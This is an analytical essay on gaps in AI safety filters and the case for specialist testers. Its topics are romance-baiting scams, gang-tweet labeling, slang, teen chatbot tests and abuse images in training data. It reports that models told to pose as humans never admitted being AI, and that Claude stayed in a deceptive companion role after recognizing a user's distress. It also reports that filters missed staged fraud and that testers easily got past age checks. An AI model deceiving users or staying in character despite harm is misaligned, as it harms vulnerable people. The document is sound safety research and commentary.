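Gressel and colleagues could not ethically send real victims' conversations to outside companies, so they had GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model, write 250 romance-baiting dialogues. Each covered seven days, with 30 to 50 turns a day, and stopped before the Sinker. The model worked from themes in a scammers' playbook, such as orders disguised as care ("Be good and go to bed obediently!"), a tragic past and plans for a shared future. GPT-4.1 then checked the dialogues for these themes, and three human experts on romance baiting reviewed a random 40% of them.

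For comparison, the team also generated 250 dialogues each of tax scams, online-shopping scams and ordinary conversation, bringing the total to 1,000. They ran every dialogue through three filters that companies offer to developers: Meta's Llama Guard 3, OpenAI's Moderation API and Google's Perspective API. They counted a dialogue as flagged if a filter flagged any message in it.

| Type of dialogue | Llama Guard 3 | OpenAI Moderation | Google Perspective |
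|---|---|---|---|
| Tax scam | 97.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Online-shopping scam | 75.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Romance baiting | 2.0% | 18.8% | 1.6% |
| Ordinary conversation | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

The study's headline detection rate for romance-baiting dialogues is 0.0%, although its table shows that the filters flagged some. The researchers counted all of those flags as false positives because the filters had flagged harmless content. For example, OpenAI's filter labeled a teasing remark about the other person's awkwardness as harassment. According to the *USENIX Security ’26 Artifact Appendix* (2026), which explains how to repeat the test, an AI judge sorts the flags into true and false positives. The exact zero therefore depends on a model's judgment, unlike the low flag rates for Llama Guard and Perspective.

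OpenAI's filter flagged 47 scam dialogues and only one ordinary conversation, so a person who reviewed the flags would have found many scammers, regardless of why it flagged them. The filter may have flagged the scam dialogues because they were long. A seven-day dialogue has about 280 turns, and a filter that misread one turn in 1,300 would wrongly flag about a fifth of such dialogues. If length is the explanation, the filter would flag real couples just as often once they had been texting for a week.

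Two of the three filters, OpenAI's and Google's, mainly look for toxic or otherwise harmful language. Neither caught any of the 500 tax and shopping scams, so their failure to catch romance baiting is unsurprising. Llama Guard is a fairer test, because its categories include non-violent crimes and it caught most of these cruder scams. Tax scammers threaten people, and shopping scammers demand money back for a payment they never made. Llama Guard could recognize that sort of language, but the romance dialogues contained none of it.

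Even so, the test covered only general filters that developers can add to their own products. Gressel and colleagues didn't test the AI companies' internal monitoring or any tool built for this fraud, so their conclusion that "existing defenses remain inadequate" is broader than what they tested. Online platforms already use more than message filters against scams. *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders Across the Trust & Safety Landscape* (Kelley, Rousso-Schindler and colleagues, 2026), a study based on workshops with 43 trust and safety experts, lists browser warnings and programs that assess whole accounts among the common methods.

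There are also detectors built specifically for romance scams. *Real-time Chatbot Romance Scam Detection in Stage Classification* (2026) describes one that uses GPT-4o to assign messages to stages of a scam, with the earlier conversation as context. The stages come from a seven-part model by Monica Whitty, a researcher who had studied the fraud. Her model runs from the victim's wish for an ideal partner to a second round of victimization.

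### From the message to the account

A more sensitive message filter would not have solved the problem, because hardly any single step in a romance scam is suspicious. A reminder to eat lunch looks the same whether it comes from the victim's mother or from a scammer in a compound in Myanmar. Someone who knows the fraud would look at the order of events, or "crime script": a wrong number turns into a friendship, the new friend takes an interest in the victim's job and savings, the conversation moves to another app, and investments come up. Gressel and colleagues therefore recommend "long-horizon detection", in which software examines how a whole conversation develops and looks for patterns such as rapid intimacy followed by talk of money.

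Their own interviews suggest that this will be hard for an AI company. A worker who uses ChatGPT to translate one message reveals only that message. After the handover, the person who asks for money may use a different account, or no AI at all. The messaging app carries the entire relationship, but it is often encrypted. But the AI company can see the worker's account, which may contain fragments of dozens of relationships. An honest person might want help with a tender message to one partner, but few honest people need to tell forty partners the same tragic life story. A romance novelist's account might look similar, so someone has to review the account before closing it.

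The interviews are also the reason the filter test included no request for money. A tester who hadn't learned from them might well have written complete scams, from the first hello to the fake trading platform. The filters would probably have caught more of those, giving the company false confidence.

Some critics think AI companies look for misuse in the wrong place. In *AI safety is not a model property*, a 2024 essay in AI Snake Oil, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the example of phishing. A phishing email is an ordinary email, perhaps about an urgent deadline, with a link in it. The harm is in the page behind the link, which the model has no access to, so a model could avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails. They conclude that the main defenses against misuse belong outside the model, where criminals use its output. For phishing,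 those defenses are email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses.

They allow exceptions for material that is harmful however it is used, such as sexual images of children. A reply titled *AI safety is sometimes a model property* objects to the blanket rule, arguing that some safety measures work best in the model and others in the surrounding system.

Romance baiting mostly fits Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. The Line is even harder to spot than a phishing email, since it doesn't need a link. But one finding supports the reply. Gressel and colleagues instructed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to pose as a person, then asked each model directly, 100 times, whether it was AI. None ever answered that it was. A rule requiring a truthful answer would hinder fully automated scams, and a model needs little context to follow it. The rule wouldn't stop workers who copy and paste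 a model's messages, and it would need an exception for fiction and games.

Narayanan and Kapoor also allow for investigation by the AI company. They point out in a footnote that it is easier to judge an account after hundreds of requests than to judge each request as it arrives, and that an actual attack can be evidence of the user's intent. Fraud investigators work in much the same way, starting from a victim or a tip and collecting everything connected with it.

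### What the companies' investigators found

OpenAI was already doing this before the study came out. In February, OpenAI (2025) reported that it had banned a group of accounts, apparently in Cambodia, that were translating and writing short comments for a romance and investment scam. Meta had found related activity on its own platform. Gressel and colleagues warned OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta about romance baiting that August. OpenAI's investigators must already have known about it, though the people who maintained the filter may not have. By October, according to OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025), the company had also banned fraud networks that probably came from Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria.

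The case only partly supports the idea that specialists see what insiders miss. The general filters missed the fraud, but at least one company's investigators caught it. A fraud specialist could still have helped by telling the filter team what the investigators knew.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) shows in detail what an account can reveal. A network that very likely operated from Cambodia ran a fake dating agency for Indonesian men. It found them through social media advertisements aimed at people interested in golf, yachts and fine dining. A chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist sent them to Telegram, where human workers using ChatGPT took part in the conversation. The "receptionist" later passed each man to a "mentor", who pressed him to pay for a series of tasks. The insiders had described a similar handover to Gressel and colleagues.

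The most incriminating material was administrative. The scammers used ChatGPT to write daily reports that listed each victim, the staff assigned to him and a "kill value", the amount the scammers hoped to take from him at the end. They also used it to translate between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking workers. One or more users gave their occupation as "scammer" when asking for tax advice. A filter for romantic manipulation would not be designed to catch a staff report or a tax question.

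In July, OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) described another network, probably in or near the Cambodian town of Poipet. Its members ran romance and investment scams and fake gambling sites, and posed as police officers collecting fines. The accounts again held office paperwork, including records of workers' debts, salary deductions and disciplinary fines, and advertisements for "chatter" jobs with flights and meals included. Some conversations mentioned detention and escape attempts. An investigator who knew how compounds recruit would recognize signs of forced labor, and might consider the danger to the workers before deciding what to do about the accounts.

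OpenAI began that investigation because of a tip from WhatsApp, not its own monitoring. The company estimates that the network may have been in contact with hundreds of targets, but it relied on the scammers' own messages and could not confirm the losses they mentioned. All the companies' reports are also limited as evidence because they cover only the networks that investigators caught, and nobody knows how many they missed.

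Anthropic has encountered more automated romance fraud. Its threat report (2025) included a bot that wrote messages for romance scammers. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) described a Chinese app studio that had built more than 20 dating apps and filled them with characters run by Claude, while advertising the service as fully human. Over two weeks in April, more than 4,700 of these characters talked to at least 25,000 people and sent about 2.36 million messages. Unlike romance baiting, this fraud charged users to keep chatting, but it relied on the same kind of conversation. The studio also hired real people, about one for every three AI characters, to handle video calls and make the apps look genuine.

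Anthropic's explanation of why Claude went along supports Narayanan and Kapoor. The studio's instructions looked like those of an ordinary companion app, and the deception was "not visible from inside any exchange". It was visible only in the larger pattern, which included thousands of characters and apps designed to hide their payment systems from the app stores' reviewers. But in a few of the exchanges Anthropic sampled, Claude identified the harm in its written reasoning, including when users disclosed a serious illness or acute distress, and stayed in character anyway. In those cases the model had enough information, and better training might have helped.

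Anthropic closed the studio's accounts and passed details to Apple, Google and other AI companies. But the studio had bought its access through resellers that rotate large numbers of accounts, which makes bans much less of an obstacle. In a separate case in the same report, the operator of a platform for biology researchers was back within days. Criminals who run an open-weight model on their own computers have no account for an AI company to close. The remaining defenses against them are at messaging apps, banks and cryptocurrency exchanges, where many fraud investigators already work.

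## Youth workers and the posts of gang-involved teenagers

A teenager's post about a dead friend or a rival gang is hard to classify, because a stranger and a neighbor may read it in opposite ways. Many safety filters learn from examples that people have labeled harmful or harmless, so if the labelers misread the examples, the filters learn their mistakes.

Researchers at Columbia University ran into this problem when they tried to build software to direct outreach workers in Chicago to young people at risk of violence. *Using Natural Language Processing and Qualitative Analysis to Intervene in Gang Violence* (2016) describes an early stage of the project. Two young Chicagoans translated tweets by gang-involved teenagers for a team of social workers, who noticed that threats often followed posts about the shooting of someone close to the teenager. The researchers therefore looked for signs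 of loss as well as aggression, hoping that someone could reach a grieving teenager before he sought revenge.

### Two locals and two students

In *Annotating Twitter Data from Vulnerable Populations*, Patton, Blandfort and colleagues (2019) tested how much the choice of labeler matters by having two pairs of people label the same 1,851 tweets, all with images, for aggression, loss and substance use. The tweets came from 173 accounts. The researchers found these by starting with Gakirah Barnes, a self-described gang member who died in 2014 at 17, and working outward through the people she talked to.

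A violence-prevention organization in Chicago chose the first pair for their knowledge of local gangs and slang. One was an outreach worker in her late twenties, and the other a man in his early twenties from the community. Both were African American. The researchers taught them to use the labeling software but gave them no definitions of the three labels, because they wanted to learn from the pair what counted as aggression.

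The second pair were master's students in social work, both women in their early twenties, one African American and one white. They had experience in areas such as criminal justice and work with young people of color. The researchers taught them about Chicago's geography and gang rivalries, had them observe 20 of the accounts for a week, and corrected their first 100 labels. Few content moderators have probably had this much preparation for one city.

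| Labeler | Aggression | Loss | Substance use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local expert 1 | 13.4% | 18.6% | 12.6% |
| Local expert 2 | 20.3% | 11.8% | 12.3% |
| Student 1 | 2.9% | 15.9% | 11.7% |
| Student 2 | 4.8% | 15.3% | 17.2% |

The four labelers found similar amounts of loss and substance use, but the experts found about four times as much aggression as the students. When Patton and colleagues combined each pair's labels, the two pairs disagreed about aggression in 19% of the tweets. In about 95% of those disagreements, the experts saw aggression and the students did not.

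The correlation between the two experts' labels for aggression was 0.54, compared with 0.23 for the two students. The students disagreed on fewer tweets, 5.7% compared with 13.4% for the experts, but mostly because both left nearly everything unlabeled. The published rates imply that the experts agreed that about 190 tweets showed aggression, while the students agreed on about 20.

### Hands, houses and faces

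A researcher then interviewed the experts about 60 of the tweets that had caused disagreement. Some of their labels depended on recognizing places, objects or faces. They identified a house with a line of people outside as a place that sold drugs. One expert recognized a handmade card as the kind people send from prison, so she labeled it as loss. The people in one drawing were local rappers who had been killed.

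Most of the disagreements over aggression involved hand gestures. "Throwing up" a gang's sign means claiming membership or support, and "throwing down" the sign means insulting the gang. Hand gestures appeared in 572 tweets, and the two pairs disagreed about aggression in 42% of these, which accounts for about 240 of the roughly 350 disagreements.

This didn't show in the students' own labels. Gestures didn't make either student significantly more likely to see aggression, and didn't make the two disagree. Guns did make them disagree, and they gave conflicting labels to more than a third of the tweets that showed a handgun. A supervisor who checked their disagreements would therefore have discussed guns with them.

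Patton and colleagues point out that hiring more non-experts and seeing where they agree, a common remedy for unreliable labels, would probably not have revealed what the gestures meant. Agreement is a good test for carelessness or vague instructions, but it can't expose a mistake that everyone makes. The researchers didn't hire another ten students to test whether more labelers would help. One of the ten might have recognized the gestures from growing up in the right part of Chicago, but the others would have outvoted her.

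The students also labeled substance use where the experts did not. The pairs disagreed about it in a quarter of the 185 tweets that showed a joint, and in about 95% of those cases only the students applied the label. The experts presumably thought a joint was too ordinary to be what the post was about. But it isn't clear that the students were wrong. A companion paper, *Multimodal Social Media Analysis for Gang Violence Prevention* (2018), defines substance use to include images of any drug except cigarettes and alcohol, so a visible joint counts, and nobody had given the experts a definition. The experts' reading is probably more useful for predicting violence, and the students' for enforcing a rule against pictures of drugs.

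Song lyrics show more clearly how outsiders can read too much into a post. For *Artificial Intelligence and Inclusion*, Frey, Patton and colleagues (2018) hired two young men who had left gangs to interpret 185 tweets from the same project. One tweet seemed to deny involvement in a killing, but the men recognized it as a line by the Chicago rapper Lil Durk. They also caught an insult that outsiders could miss, in a remark about smoking marijuana where the writer had named the drug after a dead rival.

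The two men didn't think of their knowledge as expertise, and at first they left out whatever they assumed everyone knew. Frey and colleagues had to sit them down with people who didn't know the neighborhood to find out what needed explaining. Safety teams could learn from this, since a company that simply sends a lived-experience expert a spreadsheet may conclude that he has little to add.

### How far to trust the experts

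The study had only two outreach workers and two students, so it can't show how others in either group would label the tweets. The gap in aggression labels is far too large to be explained by the choice of tweets, but it could depend heavily on the choice of people. The experts also disagreed with each other, including over hand gestures.

Also, nobody recorded what happened after the tweets, so we don't know whether the hundreds that only the experts labeled aggressive were more likely to lead to violence. The experts admitted that they sometimes clicked the wrong label by accident, perhaps because they worked fast. On average, they finished the whole set within 48 hours of receiving it.

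Patton and colleagues suggest that each pair may have had a motive that skewed its labels. If the experts missed a real threat, someone they knew could die, so they may have labeled doubtful tweets as aggressive to be safe. The students had less to lose from missing a threat, and they may have avoided the label because they didn't want to reinforce stereotypes of young Black men. Either motive could widen the gap even if both pairs knew the same amount. But a general habit of caution doesn't easily explain why so many disagreements involved hand gestures, and the experts could say what particular gestures meant. Knowledge probably accounts for much of the gap, though we can't tell from the study how much.

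Expert labels are not stable either. For *Detecting and Reducing Bias in a High Stakes Domain*, Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2019) asked the project's experts to review 329 tweets from a separate set that already carried the aggression label. The experts disputed the label on 39 of them, or 12%.

The same paper shows how engineers and specialists can divide the work. Without the experts' help, the computer scientists found a fault in software that the project had trained to detect aggression. In more than 10% of the tweets it classed as aggressive, the software relied heavily on words like "a" and "on". When they inserted "on" into 800 tweets, it reclassified about 5% of them from harmless to aggressive. To fix the fault, they needed the experts, who marked the words that had made them see aggression. The team used these to train a new model, which relied much less on the meaningless words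 and was slightly more accurate.

The Chicago study is better evidence for hiring specialists than the 2019 crime forecast or the romance-baiting research, because both pairs examined the same material and the researchers published the differences. But the people who missed the gestures were social workers in training, and only one of the two who caught them was an outreach worker. The study therefore supports hiring for local knowledge more than for profession, and a youth worker from Boston might do no better than the students.

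This makes recruitment difficult for a company with users all over the world, which cannot keep two experts on staff for every neighborhood. *Detecting Gang-Involved Escalation on Social Media Using Context* (2018), another paper from the project, notes that language and behavior vary from gang to gang, and Frey and colleagues found that conflicts between gangs changed constantly.

Patton and colleagues offer a partial solution. They trained a simple model to predict which tweets the two pairs would disagree about, using guns, hand gestures and other things people had marked in the images. After only 50 tweets, it scored about 0.55 on a 0-to-1 scale that combines precision and recall, compared with about 0.25 for a baseline. Ordinary moderators could handle most posts and pass the doubtful ones to a local expert. The company would still need experts to label the first batch, and probably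 a new batch whenever the slang changed.

### Have language models caught up?

The software in the Chicago project was primitive by today's standards. Language models are trained on far more slang than any youth worker has encountered, so they might have made this kind of expertise unnecessary.

*Understanding Gen Alpha's Digital Language* (Mehta and Giunchiglia, 2025) tested children, adults and four AI models on 100 expressions from games, social media and online video. Manisha Mehta, the first author, was about to start ninth grade, according to 404 Media's *AI Models And Parents Don't Understand 'Let Him Cook'*. The test covered each expression's basic meaning, how that meaning changes with context, and whether the expression could be harmful. One expression, "let him cook", can mean that someone is good at a game and should be left to play, or that he is about to make a fool of himself.

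| Group | Basic meaning | Context | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 children aged 11 to 14 | 98.0% | 96.0% | 92.0% |
| 18 parents | 68.0% | 42.0% | 35.0% |
| 12 professional moderators | 72.0% | 45.0% | 38.0% |
| Anthropic's Claude | 68.1% | 56.2% | 42.3% |
| OpenAI's GPT-4 | 64.2% | 52.3% | 38.4% |
| Google's Gemini | 62.4% | 48.7% | 36.2% |
| Meta's Llama 3 | 58.3% | 42.1% | 32.5% |

The best model recognized harm slightly more often than the moderators, so the problem was not limited to AI. The models did fairly well with open insults and threats. Claude caught 75.8% of these, but only 48.9% of the harm hidden behind jokes or friendly words.

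The test favored the children. Mehta and Giunchiglia scored the models against meanings that children had approved, and those may well have been the same children who took the test. The children also saw screenshots from the platforms, whereas the models got only the expression and a question about it. Nobody could tell from the words "let him cook" alone whether a particular player was sincere. No youth workers took part, so we can't tell whether they would have scored more like the children or more like the parents. That gap matters for recruitment because a company can hire a youth worker much more easily than it can hire a child.

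In a Chinese study, context helped a model tell which remarks hurt young people. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harmless to You, Hurtful to Me!*, asked 66 people aged 13 to 21 to pick out online remarks that hurt them but that adults had judged harmless. GPT-4o correctly sorted 61% of a mixture of hurtful and harmless remarks. When the researchers also gave it details such as the young person's age and who had made the remark, its accuracy rose to about 68%. The same remark can be a joke from a friend but an insult from a stranger, and participants took hurtful remarks from their families most seriously. The model still missed many short, sarcastic remarks.

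Models can also detect hostility that isn't there. Dorn, Chance and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger*, collected tweets from Los Angeles and had African American speakers of African American Vernacular English label the emotions in those that used a lot of the dialect. Measured against these labels, GPT-4o-mini wrongly detected anger nearly three times as often in such tweets as in the rest. For SpanEmo, a widely used program for detecting emotions, the rate was 60%, compared with 25% for the rest. The models' anger labels matched those of people outside the community more closely than those of people inside it, and both the models' and the outsiders' labels were more closely tied to swearing. The insiders found more of nearly every emotion than the outsiders did, so they weren't simply more lenient; as in Chicago, the two groups were reacting to different things.

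Tests published in 2026 suggest that models have become better at vocabulary, at least when they can see how people use a word. *Large language models can disambiguate opioid slang on social media* (2026) supports the claim in its title with tests that included made-up drug terms. No model could have learned these terms in training, so it had to infer their meaning from the rest of the tweet. *Do Language Models Know Their Slang?* (2026) finds that models still do worse than people on queer slang. But when the models saw the term in a sentence, none of the definitions that the researchers checked by hand was completely wrong, though some missed cultural nuances.

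*Far Out* (2026) tested models on Australian and Indian slang. They produced the right term at most 13% of the time but picked it from a list up to 80% of the time. The higher figure is more relevant to a safety filter, because recognizing slang matters more there than producing it.

*The Slang Gap* (Montes Delijorge, 2026) reports less encouraging results from Alice, a company that sells safety testing to AI developers. Alice tested three free chatbots with messages that hid risks to teenagers in slang. The chatbots mostly noticed open distress, but all three missed a coded request that pointed to child exploitation. This was a small test of unnamed products by a company with an interest in finding problems, and adults who pose as teenagers may use slang that no teenager would. But the results suggest that some chatbots available to teenagers in July 2026 still had the weakness that Mehta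 and Giunchiglia found.

Newer models have probably closed much of the gap in vocabulary, but nobody seems to have repeated the children's test on the current leading models, and the gap in recognizing hidden harm may remain. Even perfect knowledge of slang would not solve the Chicago problem. A model that can search the web could identify a Lil Durk lyric, but it would have more trouble with an unmarked house, or with a quarrel between two gangs that started last week and that nobody has written about.

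### Who gets to see the labels

The most serious objection to this work is that software that finds young people in danger for an outreach worker can also find suspects for the police. Expert labels would make the software more sensitive. A filter that copied the Chicago experts would flag about four times as many tweets for aggression as one that copied the students. A false positive wastes an afternoon if an outreach worker follows it up, but a teenager may end up with a record if a police officer does.

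Frey and colleagues wrote in 2018 that New York's police were already monitoring the social media of children as young as ten, apparently without having to tell their parents. Patton and colleagues describe a New York case in which misread gestures on Facebook led to the arrest of more than 100 young Black men, some of whom had nothing to do with the crime. They contrast this with Dylann Roof, a white man whose online threats police did not notice before he murdered nine Black churchgoers in Charleston.

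Local experts can tell a lyric from a threat and one gesture from another, so involving them in labeling can prevent mistakes about individual posts. It doesn't help a teenager whose post the police have read correctly but who needed a visit from someone he trusted. The line between care and surveillance also isn't always clear. *Understanding Lexical Biases when Identifying Gang-related Social Media Communications* (2023) is about helping organizations find people who need support, but it also mentions schools that monitor students' posts to plan security for events such as the prom.

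Frey and colleagues decided to share their data and methods with community organizations but not with the police, partly for practical reasons. Violence-prevention groups can work only if people believe that talking to them won't lead to an arrest, and the researchers relied on those groups to find their experts. An AI company would face the same difficulty. It may already report some users to the authorities, and conversations with a chatbot are more private than public tweets. A good youth worker is likely to ask where the labels will go before she takes the job, and may turn it down if the answer is vague.

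Even when the police aren't involved, a more sensitive filter can do harm. Egal and Taskin (2026), in *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says*, consider software that would detect when a child tells a chatbot about abuse at home. Abuse is uncommon among the children screened (a low base rate), while complaints that a parent yelled are common, so software sensitive enough to catch the real cases would also flag thousands of ordinary complaints. Child-protection services already receive too many referrals, and the extra ones would fall most heavily on the families those services help least. Even a correct detection might not help, because existing filters can only block a message or refuse to answer, and the obvious person to notify is a parent, who may be the abuser.

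## Child-protection specialists and chatbot tests with invented teenagers

The Chicago labelers worked on posts that teenagers had already written. To test how a chatbot answers a troubled child, someone has to have the conversation, and no responsible researcher would ask a real thirteen-year-old to do it. In 2025, American organizations instead had adults open accounts as invented teenagers and talk to chatbots at length.

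### Three rounds of tests

Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates films, games and apps for parents, started by testing companion apps, whose chatbots play friends, lovers or fictional characters. It worked with Brainstorm, a mental health lab at Stanford's medical school. Common Sense Media's *AI Companions Decoded* (April 2025) covered Character.AI, Nomi, Replika and others, and concluded that nobody under 18 should use them. The testers planned to look for benefits as well as harms, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why AI companions are not kids' friends*. Nomi and Replika had age checks and Character.AI had special protections for teenagers, but the testers easily got past all of these.

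Character.AI told Mashable that it had recently added safety features for teenagers, while Nomi and Replika said their apps were for adults only. But an age limit protects teenagers only if the app can enforce it, and Replika's chief executive, Dmytro Klochko, acknowledged that some users try to get around its checks.

In September, the advocacy group ParentsTogether Action (2025) published a test of Character.AI it ran with Heat Initiative, which campaigns on online safety. Its testers, whom Mashable describes as adult online safety experts, spent 50 hours talking to 50 chatbots from accounts registered to children. They logged 669 harmful interactions, about one every four and a half minutes. Chatbots playing adults simulated sexual acts with the child accounts and told them to hide the relationship from their parents. At the time, Character.AI accepted users from the age of 13 and did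 not verify anyone's age.

The following month, Character.AI barred under-18s from extended conversations with its chatbots, according to *AI chatbot platform raises alarm over child safety*. The company told the television program *60 Minutes* that it had "always prioritized safety for all users". ParentsTogether's *Character AI just became the first major AI chatbot platform* lists the tests among the causes of the change, along with lawsuits from parents who blamed the company for their children's deaths or sexual exploitation. The lawsuits alone might well have led to the change.

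In November, Common Sense Media and Brainstorm tested the general-purpose assistants ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI, using teen accounts with the companies' protections for teenagers switched on where these existed. The chatbots missed warning signs of conditions including anxiety, depression, eating disorders, mania and psychosis. *Risk assessment finds AI chatbots aren't good for addressing teens' mental health*, a post by California's school boards association (CSBA), reports that Common Sense Media rated the chatbots against its own principles and gave them "unacceptable risk" for keeping teenagers safe. Other testers have posed as teenagers planning violence, which is a job for threat assessors.

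All three rounds are at least a year old, and the companies have since replaced most of the models. The results are therefore better evidence of what this kind of testing can find than of how today's chatbots behave.

Much of what the testers found was also harm caused by the product rather than misuse. When a chatbot proposes a secret romance to a child, no one intended harm. It is misuse when a teenager asks for help hurting herself, or when an adult designs a seductive character for children to find, which is possible on Character.AI because users can create characters. Testers need much the same knowledge to look for all of these.

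### What the specialist adds

An ML red teamer would probably test a chatbot on self-harm by asking for dangerous advice in many different ways, but many teenagers in trouble don't ask for anything dangerous. A test might instead use an invented girl of 14 who wants help with her swimming. On Monday she asks about training. By Wednesday she has mentioned that she is always cold, and that she told her mother she had eaten at a friend's house. On Friday she asks for lighter meals before a race. A chatbot that considers each question separately will give her reasonable sports advice all week. A clinician who treats eating disorders would be worried by Wednesday, and is also the sort of person who would think of writing this test.

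The November results suggest that chatbots were weakest with teenagers like her. Robbie Torney, who runs Common Sense Media's AI programs, credited the companies for their work on suicide prevention but described failures with other conditions, which together affect about 20% of young people. One plausible reason is that companies can easily train a model to react to the word "suicide". Mania is harder to train for because it may look like enthusiasm. If a boy hasn't slept for three nights and wants help with a business plan he thinks is brilliant, an overly compliant chatbot will help with the plan and miss the signs of mania.

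Grooming, like romance baiting, happens in stages. An adult gives a child attention, becomes the one person who understands her, asks her to keep the friendship private, and brings in sex so gradually that each step seems small. A filter for sexual content reacts only near the end. "Don't tell your mom about us" contains no sexual word, but a child-protection worker would want the conversation to stop there. A tester who knows the sequence can keep talking long enough to find out whether the chatbot follows it, and mark the reply where the chatbot went wrong.

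In Mehta and Giunchiglia's slang test, however, even professional moderators spotted far less of the possible harm than children did. A teenager invented by a psychiatrist may therefore not write like a real one, and a chatbot may treat her differently. A safety team could ask teenagers to correct the invented teenager's messages without showing them the chatbot's replies.

### How well the tests stand up

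Meta told Education Week (2025) that the November test came before important updates, and that the company trains its AI not to discuss self-harm, suicide or eating disorders with teenagers in ways unsuitable for their age. A developer can raise the first objection against any published test, and testers can settle it by repeating the same conversations on the updated model. Meta could do that itself if the testers shared their scripts.

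OpenAI complained that the assessment didn't reflect safeguards such as crisis hotlines, reminders to take a break and notifications to parents, though Common Sense Media had turned on the protections for teenagers where it could. Notifications are harder to test because the tester must also invent the parents. They may also reach few real families. Common Sense Media told the US Senate that about seven in ten teenagers use AI chatbots but only 37% of parents know that their own teenager uses AI (Torney, 2025, *Testimony of Robbie Torney*). A parent who doesn't know about the chatbot is unlikely to have set up alerts from it. Protections for teenagers also depend on the company knowing which users are teenagers, and OpenAI's age-prediction software makes errors.

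Testers who look for harmful responses will find more of them than an ordinary teenager would, so the 669 interactions don't show that a child on Character.AI would have met something harmful every four and a half minutes. The total also depends on what counts as one interaction. If a chatbot brings up a secret romance eight times, a tester could count one harmful interaction or eight.

This objection matters less than it seems to. A company that learns its chatbot has told a child to deceive her parents has a fault to fix, however rare it is, and 50 hours of testing with 50 characters is enough to rule out the possibility that the results came from one freak conversation. The tests can't show how often real teenagers run into the same thing, but the companies could estimate that from their own records, which outsiders can't see.

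It's more troubling that the testers judged their own results. ParentsTogether Action and Heat Initiative campaign against the practices they were testing for, and they decided what counted as harmful. Common Sense Media also presses for new rules, but it brought in Stanford's clinicians. That added expertise but did less for independence, since the clinicians were partners in the project. A stronger test would give the transcripts to two outside clinicians, hide the company's name, and publish how often the two agreed. Gressel and colleagues did something similar with part of their interviews from the scam compounds.

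The tests also leave a gap in the case for hiring child-protection specialists. The companies had the chance to find these failures, because they own the chatbots and hold the conversations, but nobody outside knows whether their staff missed the failures or knew about them and tolerated them. A new specialist would help if the staff missed them, but if they already knew, she would also need the authority to delay a product.

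### The abuse images in LAION-5B

A 2023 discovery about LAION-5B makes a better case. LAION-5B is a public index of billions of online images and their captions. A German nonprofit compiled it, and developers used it to help train Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator. By the time of the discovery, offenders were already using such generators to make sexual images of children. According to Fortune (2023), anti-abuse researchers believed the generators produced these images by combining what they had learned from adult pornography and from innocent photos of children.

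That explanation was incomplete. Another researcher had noticed suspicious keywords in a public dataset's captions and tipped off David Thiel, the chief technologist of the Stanford Internet Observatory, which studied the abuse of online services. Thiel started work that September, Fortune (2023) reported, and published the results in December as *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*. (CSAM stands for child sexual abuse material.)

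Thiel mainly compared hashes, which are short codes that a program calculates from files. Child-protection organizations keep lists of hashes for images that their analysts have confirmed as abuse, so a researcher can check a huge collection against a list without looking at any pictures. Thiel used both cryptographic hashes, which match only exact copies of a file, and perceptual hashes, such as those Microsoft's PhotoDNA calculates, which also match resized or slightly altered copies. Because the lists cover only images already identified, Thiel also searched for pictures that closely resembled the known ones and ran software that classifies images.

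The search found 3,226 suspected images, and outside experts confirmed 1,008 of them, 404 Media reported. The Stanford team followed guidance from the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children and had the Canadian Centre for Child Protection validate the findings, according to Axios' *Child abuse images found in AI training data* (2023).

LAION took its datasets down at once. It put LAION-5B back online the next year with thousands of links removed, according to 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online After Being ‘Cleaned’ of Child Sexual Abuse* (2024). Removing the links couldn't change the models that developers had already trained.

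It is less clear how much the models learned from these images. Even 3,226 images are fewer than one in a million in a dataset of this size, so the older explanation may still account for most of what image generators can do. But the known images show real children, and training on them was wrong whether or not it made the software better at producing similar ones.

This example nearly meets all three conditions for a full case. Thiel found and documented a failure that the people who built or used the dataset had more than a year to find first. They may not have known how. Fortune quotes an impression that the makers of LAION-5B were AI enthusiasts with little experience of such safety measures. Volunteers might also have struggled to get hash lists, but a company with a commercial image generator could have asked for help.

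The search needed both engineers and specialists. Thiel is a technologist, and the specialists' own theory had missed the problem, but the search worked because an engineer applied lists that child-protection analysts had spent years compiling. A safety team could get much of this benefit from one person who knows that these child-protection organizations exist and what they can check.

### When the test is itself a crime

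Thiel did not need a model to produce an abuse image, but a company that tests whether its own image generator can do so faces a legal problem. In Britain it is a crime to make, possess or distribute such images, and the UK Government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a factsheet on the new law, confirms that this includes images made with AI. A tester who asks for one and gets it may have committed a serious offense, so the legal risk is greatest for people testing the models most likely to produce them. The IWF (2025) warned that even a tester who produced an image by accident could be committing an offense.

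The UK Government's *Crime and Policing Bill Supplementary Delegated Powers Memorandum* concluded that developers "cannot identify when safeguards fail". According to the UK AI Security Institute, most developers have had to rely on indirect and imperfect methods.

Text-only chatbots can cause the same difficulty, because British law also forbids possessing advice on how to abuse children sexually. If a chatbot gave such advice, the tester's saved transcript could be illegal, and the tester might have to prove a legitimate reason for keeping it.

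Parliament has now given ministers the power to authorize people to test technology for illegal material and to give them a defense against prosecution. The power is in sections 111 and 112 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which came into force on June 29, 2026. An earlier version covered only child sexual abuse images. Hanson (2025) explained in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* that ministers had widened it to include grooming advice, extreme pornography and sexual images of adults who have not consented.

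The government can attach conditions to an authorization, charge fees for it and withdraw it. It can also make breaking the conditions a crime punishable by a fine. It expects to authorize only a small number of organizations. The UK Government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* mentions AI developers and charities such as the IWF as candidates.

However, the two sections only allow ministers to write regulations, which both houses of Parliament must then approve. The government does not appear to have made any yet. Until it does, nobody can use the new defense, and a British company that directly tests an image generator takes the same risk as before.

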